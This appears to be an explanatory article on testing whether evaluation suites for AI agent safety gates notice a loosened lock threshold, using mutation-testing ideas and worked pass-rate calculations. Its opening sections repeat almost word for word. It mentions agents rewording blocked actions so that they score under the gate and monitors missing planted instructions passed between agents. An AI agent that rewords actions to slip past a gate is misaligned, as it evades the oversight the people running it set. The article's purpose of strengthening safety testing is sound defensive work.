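# Testing whether a safety evaluation notices a loosened threshold

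## What the test does and why a passing suite is not enough

Developers place safety gates in front of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions such as deleting files, sending payments or running commands. Before an action runs, a scoring method gives it a number, and the gate allows or blocks the action by comparing that number with a fixed value, the lock threshold (τ, or tau). Where the number measures risk, the gate blocks every action that scores τ or more.

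Developers check a gate by running an evaluation suite, which is a collection of test cases. Each case puts the system in a situation where the correct outcome has been decided in advance. The gate should block the action in a should-block case and allow it in a should-allow case. A checker, which may be code, another model or a person, decides whether the outcome was correct, and the pass rate is the share of cases in which it was.

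To test the suite, the tester copies the system, deliberately loosens the threshold τ so that the gate blocks less, reruns the same cases and looks at the pass rate. If the suite tests the threshold, the pass rate should fall, because some actions that the gate used to stop now go through. This check has no established name, but it amounts to mutation testing, an old software engineering technique, applied to a single number.

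### Two suites with the same perfect score

Suppose a gate blocks actions with a risk score of 0.7 or more, and two teams each write 200 test cases for it, half that it should block and half that it should allow. Both suites pass in full. In the first suite, all 100 should-block actions reach the gate, and 20 of them score between 0.7 and 0.8. In the second, the should-block requests are so blatant that the language model declines them and never proposes an action for the gate to score. The checker still records 100 passes for these requests because nothing dangerous happens.

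Both suites score 200 out of 200, so nobody could tell them apart from the results alone. Raising τ to 0.8 lets twenty dangerous actions through in the first suite, and its pass rate drops to 90%. The second suite stays at 100%, and would do so even if someone deleted the gate.

(A flat result does not always mean that the cases miss the gate. A suite whose should-block actions all score above 0.95 would also stay at 100% with τ at 0.8, although it would collapse without the gate. So a fall is fairly direct evidence that the suite examines the threshold, while a flat line needs a diagnosis.)

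A test suite can pass in full and still miss faults. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, studied a gate that allows, escalates or denies commands on a Linux machine. The gate decided all 61 cases in a fixed table correctly, in two separate rounds. Because a developer can tune rules until they pass a fixed table, Jing then planted 50 faults in the gate and reran the table together with the gate's self-test and some further cases. These tests missed four of the faults, and Jing attributes three of the misses to gaps in the cases. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its gate follows rules rather than a single number, so its detection rate does not generalize to thresholds.

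Test suites can have much larger gaps than that. In *SWE-Prometheus*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents to improve the upkeep of real software repositories, and used tests to check whether the agents' edits had broken anything. (They call these tests "behavior gates", although the tests don't compare a risk score with a threshold.) They also planted faults to see which tests would detect them. Of 60 repositories, 24 had tests that detected the faults, 27 had tests that missed them, three had vacuous tests, which pass without examining what they claim to examine, and six had no tests. The measured rate of broken behaviour was 13% of runs where the tests detected the planted faults, 8% where they missed them and 0% where they were vacuous. Wu and colleagues think it more likely that the weaker tests missed damage than that the agents did less of it in those repositories.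 That seems right to me, though the 0% rests on only three repositories.

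## What the test does and why a passing suite is not enough

A safety gate is a component that allows or blocks an AI agent's actions. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as deleting files, sending payments or running commands. Before an action runs, a scoring method gives it a number, and the gate compares that number with a fixed value called the lock threshold (τ, or tau). If the number measures risk, the gate blocks every action that scores τ or more.

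Developers check a gate with an evaluation suite, a collection of test cases that each put the system in a situation and specify the correct outcome in advance. The system should block the action in a should-block case and let it through in a should-allow case. A checker, which may be code, another model or a person, decides whether the system produced the correct outcome, and the pass rate is the share of cases in which it did.

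To test the suite, the tester copies the system, deliberately loosens the threshold τ so that the gate blocks less, and reruns the same cases. If the suite tests the threshold, the pass rate should fall, because some actions that the gate used to stop now go through. This check has no established name, but it amounts to mutation testing, an old software engineering technique, applied to a single number.

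### Two suites with the same perfect score

Suppose a gate blocks actions with a risk score of 0.7 or more, and two teams have each written 200 cases for it, half should-block and half should-allow. Every case in both suites passes. In the first suite, all hundred should-block actions reach the gate, and twenty of them score between 0.7 and 0.8. In the second, the should-block cases are requests so blatant that the language model declines them and never proposes an action. The gate has no actions to score in those cases, but the checker still records a hundred passes because nothing dangerous happens.

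Both suites score 200 out of 200, so nobody could tell them apart from the results alone. Raising τ to 0.8 lets twenty dangerous actions through in the first suite, and its pass rate drops to 90%. The second suite's pass rate stays at 100%, and would stay there even if someone deleted the gate.

(A flat result does not always mean that the cases miss the gate. A suite whose should-block actions all score above 0.95 would also stay at 100% with τ at 0.8, although it would fail badly without the gate. So a fall is fairly direct evidence that the suite examines the threshold, while a flat line needs a diagnosis.)

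A test suite can pass in full and still have gaps. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, studied a gate that allows, escalates or denies commands on a Linux machine. The gate decided all 61 cases in a fixed table correctly, in two separate rounds. A developer can tune a set of rules until it passes a fixed table, so Jing also planted 50 faults in the gate and reran the table together with the gate's self-test and some further cases. These tests missed four faults, three of which Jing traces to gaps in the cases. This is a single-author preprint about a gate that applies rules rather than a single numeric threshold, so its detection rate can't be generalized to thresholds.

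The holes can be much larger than that. In *SWE-Prometheus*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents to improve the upkeep of real software repositories, and used tests to check whether the agents' edits had broken anything. (They call these tests "behavior gates", although the tests don't compare a risk score with a threshold.) They also planted faults to find out which tests would detect them. Of 60 repositories, 24 had tests that detected the faults and 27 had tests that missed them; three had vacuous tests, which pass without checking what they are meant to check, and six had no tests. The measured rate of broken behaviour was 13% under the tests that detected faults, 8% under those that missed them and 0% under the vacuous ones. Wu and colleagues think it more likely that the weaker tests missed damage than that the agents did less of it. That is surely the better reading,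 though the 0% rests on only three repositories.

### Which direction is looser

Loosening a threshold means moving it so that the gate blocks fewer actions, and the direction depends on what the score measures. Raising τ loosens a gate that blocks high risk scores. Other gates admit an action only if a confidence score, such as the estimated probability that the action is safe, reaches τ. Lowering τ, for example from 0.9 to 0.8, loosens these gates.

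If the threshold change has the wrong sign, it tightens the gate, which then blocks more actions. A fall in the pass rate would come from the should-allow cases and show that the suite detects needless blocking. That may be worth knowing, but it doesn't show whether the suite would detect a gate that had started to let dangerous actions through.

The band is the range of scores between the original and the loosened threshold. In the example with risk scores, it runs from 0.7 up to, but not including, 0.8. The loosened gate allows actions in the band, which the original gate blocked, and decides all other actions as before. The size of the fall therefore depends on how many should-block cases have scores in the band. A case whose verdict changes between the two runs is a flip, and the example has twenty flips, all from pass to fail. Loosening the threshold cannot directly flip a should-allow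 case from pass to fail, because a looser gate never blocks an action that the stricter gate allowed.

### From planted errors to mutants

In *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), Gerald Weinberg described planting known errors in a program, a practice he called bebugging and which is also known as fault seeding. He took the idea from SAGE, an American air-defence system whose operators spent hours at radar screens waiting for very rare events. The system occasionally showed them an artificial aircraft, which kept them alert and, because each fake was on record, also measured how many of them an operator caught. Weinberg suggested inserting random errors into a program, keeping a hidden record of them, and using the rate at which the programmer finds them to estimate the rate at which he finds the unknown ones.

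Weinberg conceded that nobody can fake a program bug as convincingly as an aircraft on a radar screen. This is less of a problem for a loosened threshold than for most planted faults, because a wrong number in a settings file is the same whether a tester planted it or a colleague entered it carelessly.

Mutation testing plants faults in a program to judge its tests. In the standard early paper, *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) argued that tests which uncover simple errors are often also good at uncovering much more complex ones. They named this the coupling effect, and it is the reason for hoping that tests which catch small planted faults will also catch large real ones. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues also assumed that when a competent programmer gets a program wrong, it is still "close" to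 a correct one, so small faults are the ones worth planting.

Part of this carries over to a gate almost by definition. If twenty cases fail with τ at 0.8, the same twenty should fail with τ at 0.9, because the larger loosening releases every action that the smaller one releases. This assumes that the system behaves the same way in each run. But it does not follow that the suite would react to a different kind of fault, such as a route that lets some of the agent's actions skip the gate.

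In mutation testing, a mutant is a copy of the system with one deliberate fault, in this case a loosened threshold. For ordinary software, a suite kills, or detects, a mutant when at least one test that passed on the original fails on the copy. The mutation score is the share of mutants the suite kills, which was 46 out of 50, or 92%, for Jing's gate. AI agents often behave differently from one run to the next, so a single new failure is weak evidence. For them, the suite kills a mutant only if the drop in pass rate meets a rule set before the run.

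A test case can kill a mutant only if the run reaches the altered code, the alteration changes what the program does there, and that change affects something the test checks. For a gate, the action must reach the comparison, its score must lie in the band, and the checker must detect that the action went through. The suite of blatant requests in the example fails the first condition because no action ever reaches the comparison.

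A mutant that behaves exactly like the original is called an equivalent mutant, and no test can kill it. Changing a threshold can easily produce one. For example, if the scoring method returns only 0, 0.5 or 1, moving τ from 0.6 to 0.9 doesn't change any result, because only a score of 1 reaches either value. The pass rate then stays the same through no fault of the suite, which is why some definitions of the mutation score exclude equivalent mutants.

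The result also depends on what counts as a kill. *GateTruth* (2026) audited a hardware-design benchmark to measure how many planted faults its simulation tests catch. An outside review found that the count also included mutants that had failed to compile and mutants that only a separate formal check had caught. After a recount on simulation alone, 46 of the 60 test sets met the required kill rate of 95%, down from 49. A threshold test can go wrong in the same way. If a typo in the settings file crashes the system, the pass rate will fall for a reason unrelated to the gate.

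### Three numbers that people call the threshold

An evaluation of a gated system usually contains three cut-offs, and loosening them has different effects on the pass rate.

| Cut-off | What it applies to | Effect of loosening it on the pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lock threshold (τ) | The score of one action, while the system runs | Should fall, if the suite examines the threshold |
| Pass mark | The grade of one finished test case | Rises or stays the same |
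| Release bar | The pass rate of the whole suite | None; only the release decision can change |

The test moves the lock threshold and leaves the pass mark and the release bar where they are.

Published sensitivity analyses can resemble this test, but they move the pass mark. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored recorded runs of simulated robots against physical limits, counting a run as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons. They then rescored the same recordings under other limits. Raising the force limit to 500 newtons increased the average share of safe runs on a set of tabletop tasks from 78.1% to 87.0%, and lowering it to 100 newtons reduced the share to 60.9%. Doubling the joint torque limit changed nothing because the robots never came near it.

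*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did much the same for AI agents that shop, plan trips and do research on the web. A run passes the benchmark if its overall grade is at least 85% and no component scores below 3 out of 5. Over the same 1,463 runs, the pass rate was 53.86% when the required overall grade was 75%, 31.72% at 85% and 7.38% at 95%.

Both groups wanted to know whether their rankings of models hold when the limits change. The rankings mostly do, which is good news for that purpose. But in 33 of the 90 comparisons that Fan and colleagues made under moderate changes to the limits, the new limit made no difference to any run, so no model's result changed. Leaving those out lowers the average agreement between the old and new rankings from 0.84 to 0.75, where 1 means an identical order. A tester who loosens a gate faces the same problem, because a steady result means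 little if no run falls near the changed threshold.

The practical danger is that one setting serves as the cut-off for both the gate and the checker. Suppose the checker reads τ from the same file as the gate to decide which actions the gate should block. Raising τ to 0.8 then also changes the expected answers, and the checker passes all twenty released actions. Each case needs an expected outcome that does not depend on the current value of τ.

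The release bar can also hide a fall in the pass rate. If a team releases at 90% or above, the first suite in the example would still meet the bar after dropping from 100% to 90%, so the tester has to compare the two pass rates directly.

### How the test differs from tuning

Tuning a threshold means using the test cases to find the best value of τ, weighing the dangerous actions that get through against the harmless ones that the gate stops. The loosening test instead treats the current τ as correct and checks the test cases. The tester deliberately sets a worse value, in a copy that never goes into service, and sees whether the cases detect the change.

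This assumes that the original τ is independently justified. If actions that score 0.75 are harmless, a gate that lets them through is an improvement, and a suite that stays at 100% has missed nothing.

Confusing tuning the gate with testing the suite can do harm. Suppose a suite stays at 100% when τ goes from 0.7 to 0.8. If the suite contains no should-block case with a score between 0.7 and 0.8, this result is no evidence that 0.8 is safe. Someone testing the suite would check for such a case first, but someone tuning the gate might conclude that 0.8 is just as safe and blocks less often, and adopt it.

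## Calculating how far the pass rate should fall

Before rerunning the suite, a tester can calculate how far the pass rate should fall. The calculation is simplest when the gate is deterministic, meaning it gives the same action the same score every time, and when each case depends on one action and the gate alone decides whether that action goes through. Many real agents don't meet these conditions, but the simple case gives a prediction to compare with the rerun.

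Suppose the gate blocks an action when its score s is at least τ, and the tester raises the threshold to τ′. The decision changes only in the band, where τ ≤ s < τ′, and it always changes from block to allow. This turns a should-block case from a pass into a fail. It turns a should-allow case from a fail into a pass, because the original gate was blocking a harmless action. If the band contains B should-block cases and A should-allow cases, and the whole suite has N cases, then

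fall in pass rate = (B − A) / N

(Some gates block only scores strictly above τ. The band then excludes τ and includes τ′, which matters if the scoring method rounds its scores and many cases share a value. For a gate that admits high confidence scores, the band lies below τ and the formula stays the same.)

A should-block case passes if it scores τ or more, and a should-allow case passes if it scores below τ. The number of should-block passes at any setting therefore comes from counting should-block scores from the highest down to τ. Raising τ can't increase this number or reduce the number of should-allow passes. The overall pass rate combines both counts, so it can move either way.

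### A worked example with 200 cases

In this invented example, a suite has 120 should-block cases and 80 should-allow cases, and the gate normally blocks risk scores of 0.70 or more.

| τ | Should-block passes (of 120) | Should-allow passes (of 80) | All passes (of 200) | Pass rate | Fall, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 114 | 74 | 188 | 94% | – |
| 0.72 | 111 | 74 | 185 | 92.5% | 1.5 |
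| 0.75 | 105 | 76 | 181 | 90.5% | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 96 | 78 | 174 | 87% | 7 |
| 0.90 | 70 | 80 | 150 | 75% | 19 |
| Gate off | 0 | 80 | 80 | 40% | 54 |

At its normal threshold of 0.70, the gate lets through six dangerous actions that score below the threshold and blocks six harmless ones that score at or above it.

Raising τ to 0.80 lets through 22 more actions, of which 18 are dangerous and four are harmless. The suite loses 18 passes and gains four, so the overall pass rate should fall by (18 − 4) / 200, or 7 percentage points. Among the should-block cases alone, it should fall by 15 points, from 95% to 80%.

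The overall pass rate falls by less than half that much for two reasons. The should-block cases make up only 60% of the suite, so their 15-point drop lowers the overall pass rate by 9 points. The should-allow cases make up the other 40%, and their pass rate rises by 5 points, from 92.5% to 97.5%, which offsets 2 of those 9 points.

Subtracting neighbouring rows gives the score distribution. Of the 120 should-block cases, six score below 0.70, three from 0.70 up to 0.72, six from there up to 0.75, nine up to 0.80, 26 up to 0.90, and 70 at 0.90 or above. Raising τ from 0.70 to 0.80 therefore removes 18 passes, and raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 removes another 26. The fall depends on how many cases score between the old and new thresholds, so the pass rate doesn't drop by a fixed number of points for each 0.01 increase in τ.

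With the gate off, the pass rate is still 40%, because every harmless action is correctly allowed. Loosening the threshold can't push the pass rate any lower in this suite, so a middling figure is easy to misread. At τ = 0.90, the pass rate is 75%, even though 50 of the 120 dangerous actions go through.

The percentage also depends on how many unrelated cases the suite contains. If the team added 200 harmless cases with very low scores, raising τ to 0.80 would still release the same 18 dangerous actions, but the pass rate would fall by 14 out of 400, or 3.5 points.

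### Gains can cancel losses

If the band had contained 18 should-allow cases instead of four, the pass rate would not have changed with τ at 0.80. With 25, it would have risen by 3.5 points. In both versions, the loosened gate lets the same 18 dangerous actions through and the suite detects every one, but the overall pass rate doesn't show it.

The reversal can be large with a real guardrail. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested DonkeyRail, a public classifier meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between AI agents. It scores how closely an agent's reply resembles the records the agent has read. At the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier caught 11 of 19 replies that carried a planted instruction on to later agents, and it wrongly flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. At a higher threshold, set to reduce false alarms, it caught 1 of the 19 and wrongly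 flagged 15 of the 192.

Xiao keeps the two groups apart. A team that pooled them into one suite of 211 cases would see its pass rate rise from 63% to 84%, because the 55 gains swamp the ten losses, although the classifier had become nearly useless against the attack. (The 19 replies come from a single model and a single kind of planted instruction, in a single-author preprint, so the detection rates may not hold elsewhere.)

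This sort of cancelling is common when people compare two versions of a system by their totals. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model received extra training on medical questions. Averaged over four other tasks, 3.56% of its answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so its accuracy barely changed. *RAGFlip* (2026) examined replacements for a keyword search method. In all 45 conditions, the replacement served more queries overall but failed on some that the old method had served.

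Gains and losses in passed cases are especially likely to cancel if the developer chose τ to maximize the pass rate on the same suite. If should-allow cases outnumbered should-block cases just above τ, a slightly higher threshold would have given a higher pass rate, and if should-block cases outnumbered should-allow cases just below τ, a slightly lower one would have. So if the mix changes gradually with the score, the two kinds must be roughly equal in number near τ. A small loosening then barely lowers the pass rate, even if it releases many dangerous actions.

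The tester should therefore report the two kinds of case separately. In the example, should-block passes fell from 114 to 96 of 120, and should-allow passes rose from 74 to 78 of 80. The change in should-block passes shows whether the suite detects the loosening. The change in should-allow passes shows how much the original gate was blocking needlessly, which is useful to know but is a separate question.

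### The largest fall a loosened threshold can cause

The ceiling is the largest fall that a fault can cause directly. If b is the number of affected cases that pass at baseline, then

ceiling = b / N

Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, derives a ceiling on the fall in pass rate from the fact that a fault can only break cases that it reaches and that passed before. A loosened threshold affects only the cases with scores in the band. In the example, when τ goes to 0.80, the band contains 18 cases that pass at baseline, so the ceiling is 18 / 200, or 9 points. The four should-allow cases in the band don't count because they already fail at baseline. Measured on the should-block cases alone, the ceiling is 18 / 120, or 15 points.

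The ceiling can rule out a detection before anyone runs the test. If a team counts only a fall of at least 10 points in the overall pass rate as a detection, raising τ to 0.80 can't directly cause one, even if all 18 cases flip and nothing offsets them. The team could instead apply the 10-point rule to the should-block pass rate, where the ceiling is 15 points, or raise τ to 0.90, where 44 cases flip and the overall ceiling is 22 points. If the ceiling is zero, no passing case lies in the band, so the suite can't detect that loosening.

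A measured fall can still exceed the ceiling by chance, or because the fault affects cases indirectly. The pass rate can also rise. In a small experiment with AI agents, Yadav removed a tool and the losses exactly reached their ceiling, but total passes rose from 25 to 27 of 50.

### Predicting the flips from logged scores

A team that logs the scores and expected outcomes during the baseline run can calculate every figure in the example's table without a rerun. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Influence Is Not Authority* for a score that some guardrails use to detect hijacked agents. They took fixed scores for 24 matched cases, each with an authorized and an unauthorized version of an action, and worked out the decisions at every threshold. They found that any threshold that avoided all false alarms missed most of the unauthorized actions.

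The tester should count cases rather than interpolate, because the pass rate of a finite suite changes only at values that some case scores. In the example's table, a straight line between the rows for 0.75 and 0.80 gives a pass rate of 88.4% at τ = 0.78, but the true figure could be anywhere from 86% to 91.5%, depending on where the cases in between lie.

Xiao found this mistake in the software published with DonkeyRail. When a requested threshold was not among the values on its curve, the software estimated the error rates by drawing a straight line between neighbouring values. For one version of the classifier, the software reported that a threshold of 0.5 would flag 50% of harmless items. Counting the stored scores showed that it would flag 23 of 1,500, or 1.5%. Each of the 21 versions had at least one published error rate that was wrong.

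Before changing τ, the tester can check the log against the baseline run. In the example, the log should contain 114 should-block cases that score 0.70 or more. If it contains 118, but only 114 of those passed, then either something other than the score decided the outcome in at least four cases, or the running gate uses a different threshold.

For the rerun, predicting which cases will flip is better than predicting only the total, because a fall of exactly the predicted 7 points could come from an entirely different set of cases. If the log identifies 18 should-block cases in the band and only five flip, the mismatch is also a finding. Another safeguard may have stopped the other 13 actions, or the checker may have failed to detect that they went through.

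A log made under a strict gate doesn't show what the agent would have done after a blocked action. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, advise teams to log under the most permissive gate that is safe and to calculate the effect of stricter gates from that log. In one sandbox test, they logged runs with a gate that let everything through. From that log, they predicted that a gate that ends the run at its first block would leave harm in 3.9% of runs. In live runs with that stricter gate, harm occurred in 3.0%.

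The gap matters less for should-block cases, because they fail as soon as the dangerous action goes through. A should-allow case may require the agent to finish a longer task after the released action, and it's impossible to tell from a log of the blocked run whether the agent would have finished. If the checker requires the task to be finished, the predicted gains are therefore a maximum.

### Where the calculation fails

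The prediction can be wrong when identical scoring calls return different numbers, as can happen in the many gates that get their scores from a language model. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports running every scoring job twice and comparing the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "yes" and the probability of "no". On a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through only part of its network, the typical difference was about 0.2 to 0.5. On models that use their whole network for every input, it was about 0.00000001, which a tester can treat as zero. A shift of 0.5 would move a probability of 0.70 to 0.79, nearly the full width of the band in the example.

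A model's scores can also change between runs when its answers don't. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), five commercially hosted models judged 50 items twice. Four made the same choice both times on every item, but only one returned identical probabilities. For the other four, the average shift in probability ranged from 0.007 to 0.039, and the largest single shift was 0.111.

The formula still gives the expected fall if the tester replaces the counts with probabilities. A should-block case that scores in the band in three of ten baseline runs adds 0.3 to B. But the list of predicted flips is no longer exact, and a should-allow case can now go from pass to fail by chance. A language model used as the checker adds its own randomness. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two such judges reversed their verdicts at rates of 2.8% and 7.9% in repeated trials, even with temperature, the setting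 that controls random variation in a model's output, at zero.

Several gates in sequence cause a different error, because a later gate may stop an action that the loosened gate releases. If a second gate in the example stopped 12 of the 18 dangerous actions and let the four harmless ones through, the net fall would be (6 − 4) / 200, or one percentage point. The tester can't estimate how often both gates will miss a dangerous action by multiplying their separate miss rates. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, compared 21 pairs of safety monitors and found that 15 pairs missed harmful requests together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The language model can also act as another layer by refusing requests. Every monitor Karne tested caught requests the model would refuse anyway more often than requests it would answer.

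The calculation therefore needs both gates' scores for every case, but the log may lack some second-gate scores if cases blocked by the first gate never reach the second. Other systems send only suspicious actions to the second check. In one guardrail that Ahad and colleagues tested, 57.5% of runs with an unauthorized action passed automatically without reaching the later check. Loosening the first stage of such a system could also let some actions skip the later check.

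Agents that try again after a block also complicate the calculation. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that sends its feedback to the agent and allows two revisions, so it may judge three proposals at the same point in a task. In a test reported in *LEANGUARD* (2026), one small model that wasn't told why its calls were denied made 271 blocked calls for only 141 distinct actions. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) notes that a gate's probability of wrongly accepting something compounds with each attempt. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be about 14%.

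Suppose an agent proposes a dangerous action that scores 0.85 and, after the gate blocks it, rewords it into one that scores 0.74. With τ at 0.70, the gate blocks both. With τ at 0.80, it blocks the first but allows the second, so the case goes from pass to fail even though its first score is outside the band between 0.70 and 0.80. A tester who counts only first scores would miss this case. For should-block cases that pass at baseline, the right score to count is the lowest among the dangerous attempts, provided the agent makes the same attempts in the rerun.

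Zhao and colleagues measured the error caused by ignoring retries. They used 7,200 logged runs from a gate that let everything through to predict the harm under two gates that refuse an action and let the agent continue. Treating each refusal as the end of the run gave predictions of 24.5% and 10.0% of runs with harm, but in live runs the figures were 28.8% and 16.5%. When they reran only the runs that the new gates would have interrupted, starting from saved copies of the sandbox, the predictions improved to 27.9% and 15.8%.

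Finally, a gate's decisions may depend on its earlier decisions. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026), a single-author draft standard, describes a gate that denies requests with a risk score of 70 or more out of 100. Denials can raise an agent's later scores, and three denials start a lockout during which the gate refuses everything. In a demonstration with a real language model, three money transfer requests scored 80 each, and the third denial locked the agent out for 300 seconds.

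If a tester raised that threshold to 85, the gate would not deny the transfers and the lockout would never start. A harmless request that scores 0 and used to arrive during the lockout would then go from fail to pass, although its score is far from the band. The order of the cases also affects the result, unless the tester clears the gate's history before each case.

The threshold can move during a run. *RATION* (2026) describes a monitor that adds up quantities as an agent works, interrupts the agent when a total would exceed its threshold, and then raises that threshold to 1.5 times its previous value. Suppose the threshold starts at ten emails and the tester loosens it to 15. The original monitor interrupts the agent at the eleventh email and then raises its threshold to 15. If the agent continues, both versions interrupt it at the sixteenth email, so the loosened version interrupts it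 one time fewer.

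## Choosing how far to loosen the threshold

The calculation gives an expected fall for any loosened threshold, but the tester still has to choose one. A small loosening shows whether the suite would detect a mistake someone might plausibly make, while a very large one shows only that it can detect a broken gate. It is best to test several settings, starting with the smallest credible error and ending with the gate off.

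### What large and small loosenings show

Suppose a gate blocks actions with risk scores at or above a threshold τ of 0.70, and two suites test it. The should-block actions have scores spread from 0.70 to 1.00 in the thorough suite, but all score 0.95 in the crude one. Raising τ to 0.99 sharply lowers both suites' pass rates, so that change doesn't distinguish between them. Raising τ to 0.75 lowers only the thorough suite's pass rate.

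For the same reason, researchers who plant faults in learning systems discard those that are too easy to detect. *muPRL* (2024) describes a method for agents that learn by trial and error. The method counts a faulty agent as trivial if it fails, on average, in more than 90% of the environments where it runs. Such an agent would raise the mutation score of almost any set of tests, good or bad.

The gate-off run is still worth doing to check the set-up, and the tester should do it first. If the should-block pass rate doesn't fall even with the gate off, there is little point in trying smaller changes.

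A loosening can also be too small to detect easily. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the least steady model's probabilities shifted by 0.039 on average between runs. If a gate used that model's scores, raising τ by 0.02 would be a smaller change than this average shift. The tester would need many runs to see any effect, and might still see none.

### Building the ladder

The lowest rung should be the smallest loosening that could plausibly happen by accident. The change history of the settings file can help estimate its size, because it shows how far people usually move τ. So can the difference between the test and live settings, since someone may copy one over the other. A new scoring model can also loosen a gate without any change to τ. If it rates every action 0.03 lower than the old model, the gate behaves as if someone had raised τ by 0.03.

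Even the top rung corresponds to a mistake people make. If scores run from 0 to 1 and someone accidentally enters 70 instead of 0.70, the gate never blocks anything.

For a gate at 0.70 that developers usually adjust by 0.02, reasonable thresholds to test are 0.72, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90, plus a run with the gate off. The detection limit is the smallest tested loosening that the suite detects. In the earlier 200-case example, a rule that requires the should-block pass rate to fall by at least five points would miss τ = 0.72 and detect τ = 0.75, so the detection limit would be 0.05. The tester should also report the largest missed loosening below that limit, here 0.02, because detection may begin anywhere between the two.

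If the detection limit is larger than the smallest credible error, somebody could loosen the gate by accident and the suite would still pass. The team can then add cases with scores just above τ, or accept an error of that size.

The closest precedent is DeepCrime, a tool that plants faults in machine learning systems. One of its faults deletes part of the training data. *DeepMetis* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) explains that the tool searches for the smallest deletion that a given test set still detects. The tool first deletes 99% of the data. If the test set detects that, the tool tries 49.5%, and it keeps halving the range until the range is narrow enough.

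DeepCrime then turns the result into a score. Suppose the test set detects deletions of 25% or more, while the training data, when it serves as the test set, detects deletions of 10% or more. The test set's score is

(0.99 − 0.25) / (0.99 − 0.10) = 0.83

The division keeps the tool from penalizing a test set for missing deletions that even the training data can't detect. It is based on the assumption that a model is most sensitive to the data it trained on.

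Other work on planted faults also concentrates on the middle of the range. *MuFF* (2025) uses a binary search to find faults that tests can detect but are very close to undetectable ones. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) keeps only some settings of each fault. For example, it keeps deletions of more than 5% and up to 90% of the training data.

A binary search needs fewer reruns than a full ladder, but it assumes that a larger fault is always easier to detect. That assumption holds for a deterministic gate if the tester looks only at should-block cases. If an agent behaves differently from run to run, one unlucky result can send the search into the wrong half of the range. So I would run the whole ladder, and use a binary search only to narrow the gap between the last missed rung and the first detected one.

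### Equal score steps and quantiles

Equal threshold steps, such as 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, work badly when scores bunch together, because one step may release nothing and the next may release half the suite. People naturally choose equal steps because they enter thresholds in score units.

Ordinary training can make scores bunch. Liu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeHarbor*, a study of a guardrail for AI agents, point out that cross-entropy, a standard training objective for classifiers, tends to push even ambiguous inputs' scores towards 0 or 1. They added a second objective to counteract this. Scores also bunch when they come from a short list of fixed values.

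In *POLAR*, for example, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate for customer service agents. It looks for a sequence of steps that would undo an action, and scores that plan by its weakest step. An exact undo scores close to 1, and one that leaves a cost, such as a cancellation fee, scores lower. The gate blocks the action if it finds no plan or if the score is below 0.80, so lowering the threshold loosens the gate.

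The researchers collected 979 plans that the gate had admitted, which had only four different scores: 105 scored 0.81, 211 scored 0.855, 291 scored 0.99 and 372 scored 1. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 would therefore reject none of them. Raising it slightly past 0.81 would reject 105, and raising it further would reject no more plans until it passed 0.855.

That list can't show what a looser gate would let in. Every plan on it scored at least 0.80, so a threshold of 0.50 would also admit all 979. A tester who calculates the effect of a loosening from a log of admitted actions will always get zero.

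In a separate run, Kang and colleagues logged the scores of rejected plans too. This log covers 996 decisions for which the gate had at least one plan to score. With the threshold at 0.80, 70.7% of these decisions had a plan that met it. At 0.70 the share was 71.1%, about four more decisions, and at 0.50 it was 100%.

The airline tasks were more extreme, with 36.6% of logged decisions meeting the threshold at both 0.80 and 0.70, and 100% at 0.50. Lowering the airline threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 would have changed nothing, while lowering it to 0.50 would have released every logged decision it had blocked. On the retail tasks, all the logged decisions already met the threshold at 0.80, so loosening it could not have affected them.

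(Even a threshold of 0.50 isn't the same as gate off here. The gate still blocks actions for which it finds no plan, and actions with effects outside the system, such as sending an email, score 0 by design.)

The tester can instead set the rungs by quantiles, using the share of blocked actions in the log that each loosening would release. The tester sorts the blocked actions by their distance from τ, then moves τ just far enough to release, say, the nearest 5%, 20% and 50%. In the airline log, all of these rungs would fall between 0.70 and 0.50. If many actions share a score, there may be no threshold that releases exactly 5%, and the tester has to take the next larger share available.

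The quantiles should come from live traffic rather than from the suite. If all of a suite's should-block actions score above 0.95, a rung that releases 5% of them would lie just above 0.95. The suite might well detect that rung, even though it contains nothing between 0.70 and 0.95, where many live actions may lie. Using quantiles from live traffic makes this gap visible.

Quantiles also have a weakness, because a blocked action isn't necessarily dangerous. Kang and colleagues warn that the blocked calls in their log aren't labeled as harmful or harmless, and they suspect that the gate refused many legitimate returns and exchanges in the retail tasks. Releasing 5% of blocked actions may therefore remove much more or much less than 5% of the gate's protection.

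The two methods work best together. The tester can choose loosened thresholds, in score units, that plausible mistakes would produce, and note how many live actions and test cases each would release. Here is an invented example for a gate at 0.70 and a suite with 100 should-block cases that pass at baseline.

| τ | Reason for the rung | Blocked live actions released | Should-block cases released (of 100) |
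| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.72 | Usual size of a manual change | 0% | 0 |
| 0.75 | Difference between test and live settings | 6% | 0 |
| 0.80 | Value in an older settings file | 7% | 8 |
| 0.90 | Added to fill a large gap | 55% | 40 |
| Gate off | Someone enters 70 instead of 0.70 | 100% | 100 |

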